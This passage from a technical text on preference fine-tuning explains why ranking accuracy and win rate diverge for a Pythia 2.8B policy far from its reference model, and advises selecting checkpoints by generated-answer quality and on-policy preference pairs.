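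In the Pythia 2.8B experiment described earlier, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions when it was further away. They can diverge because ranking accuracy depends on the probabilities of responses in the dataset, many of which the policy would never write, while the win rate depends on the responses it does write. Near the reference model, an update that improves one tends to improve the other. After long training, the policy can keep separating the dataset's preferred and rejected responses in ways that make its own responses worse.

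Ranking accuracy is worth pursuing in itself when an application uses the model's likelihoods to choose between fixed answers, as some multiple-choice tests do. For a model that generates text, it is better to log ranking accuracy as one measurement among several and choose the checkpoint by the quality of its answers. This requires enough prompts, since with 500 the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points, and a fall of a point or two between checkpoints may be chance. If the win rate keeps falling while ranking accuracy rises, Chen and colleagues suggest adding preference pairs built from the policy's current responses, so that the training data is closer to the text the policy generates.
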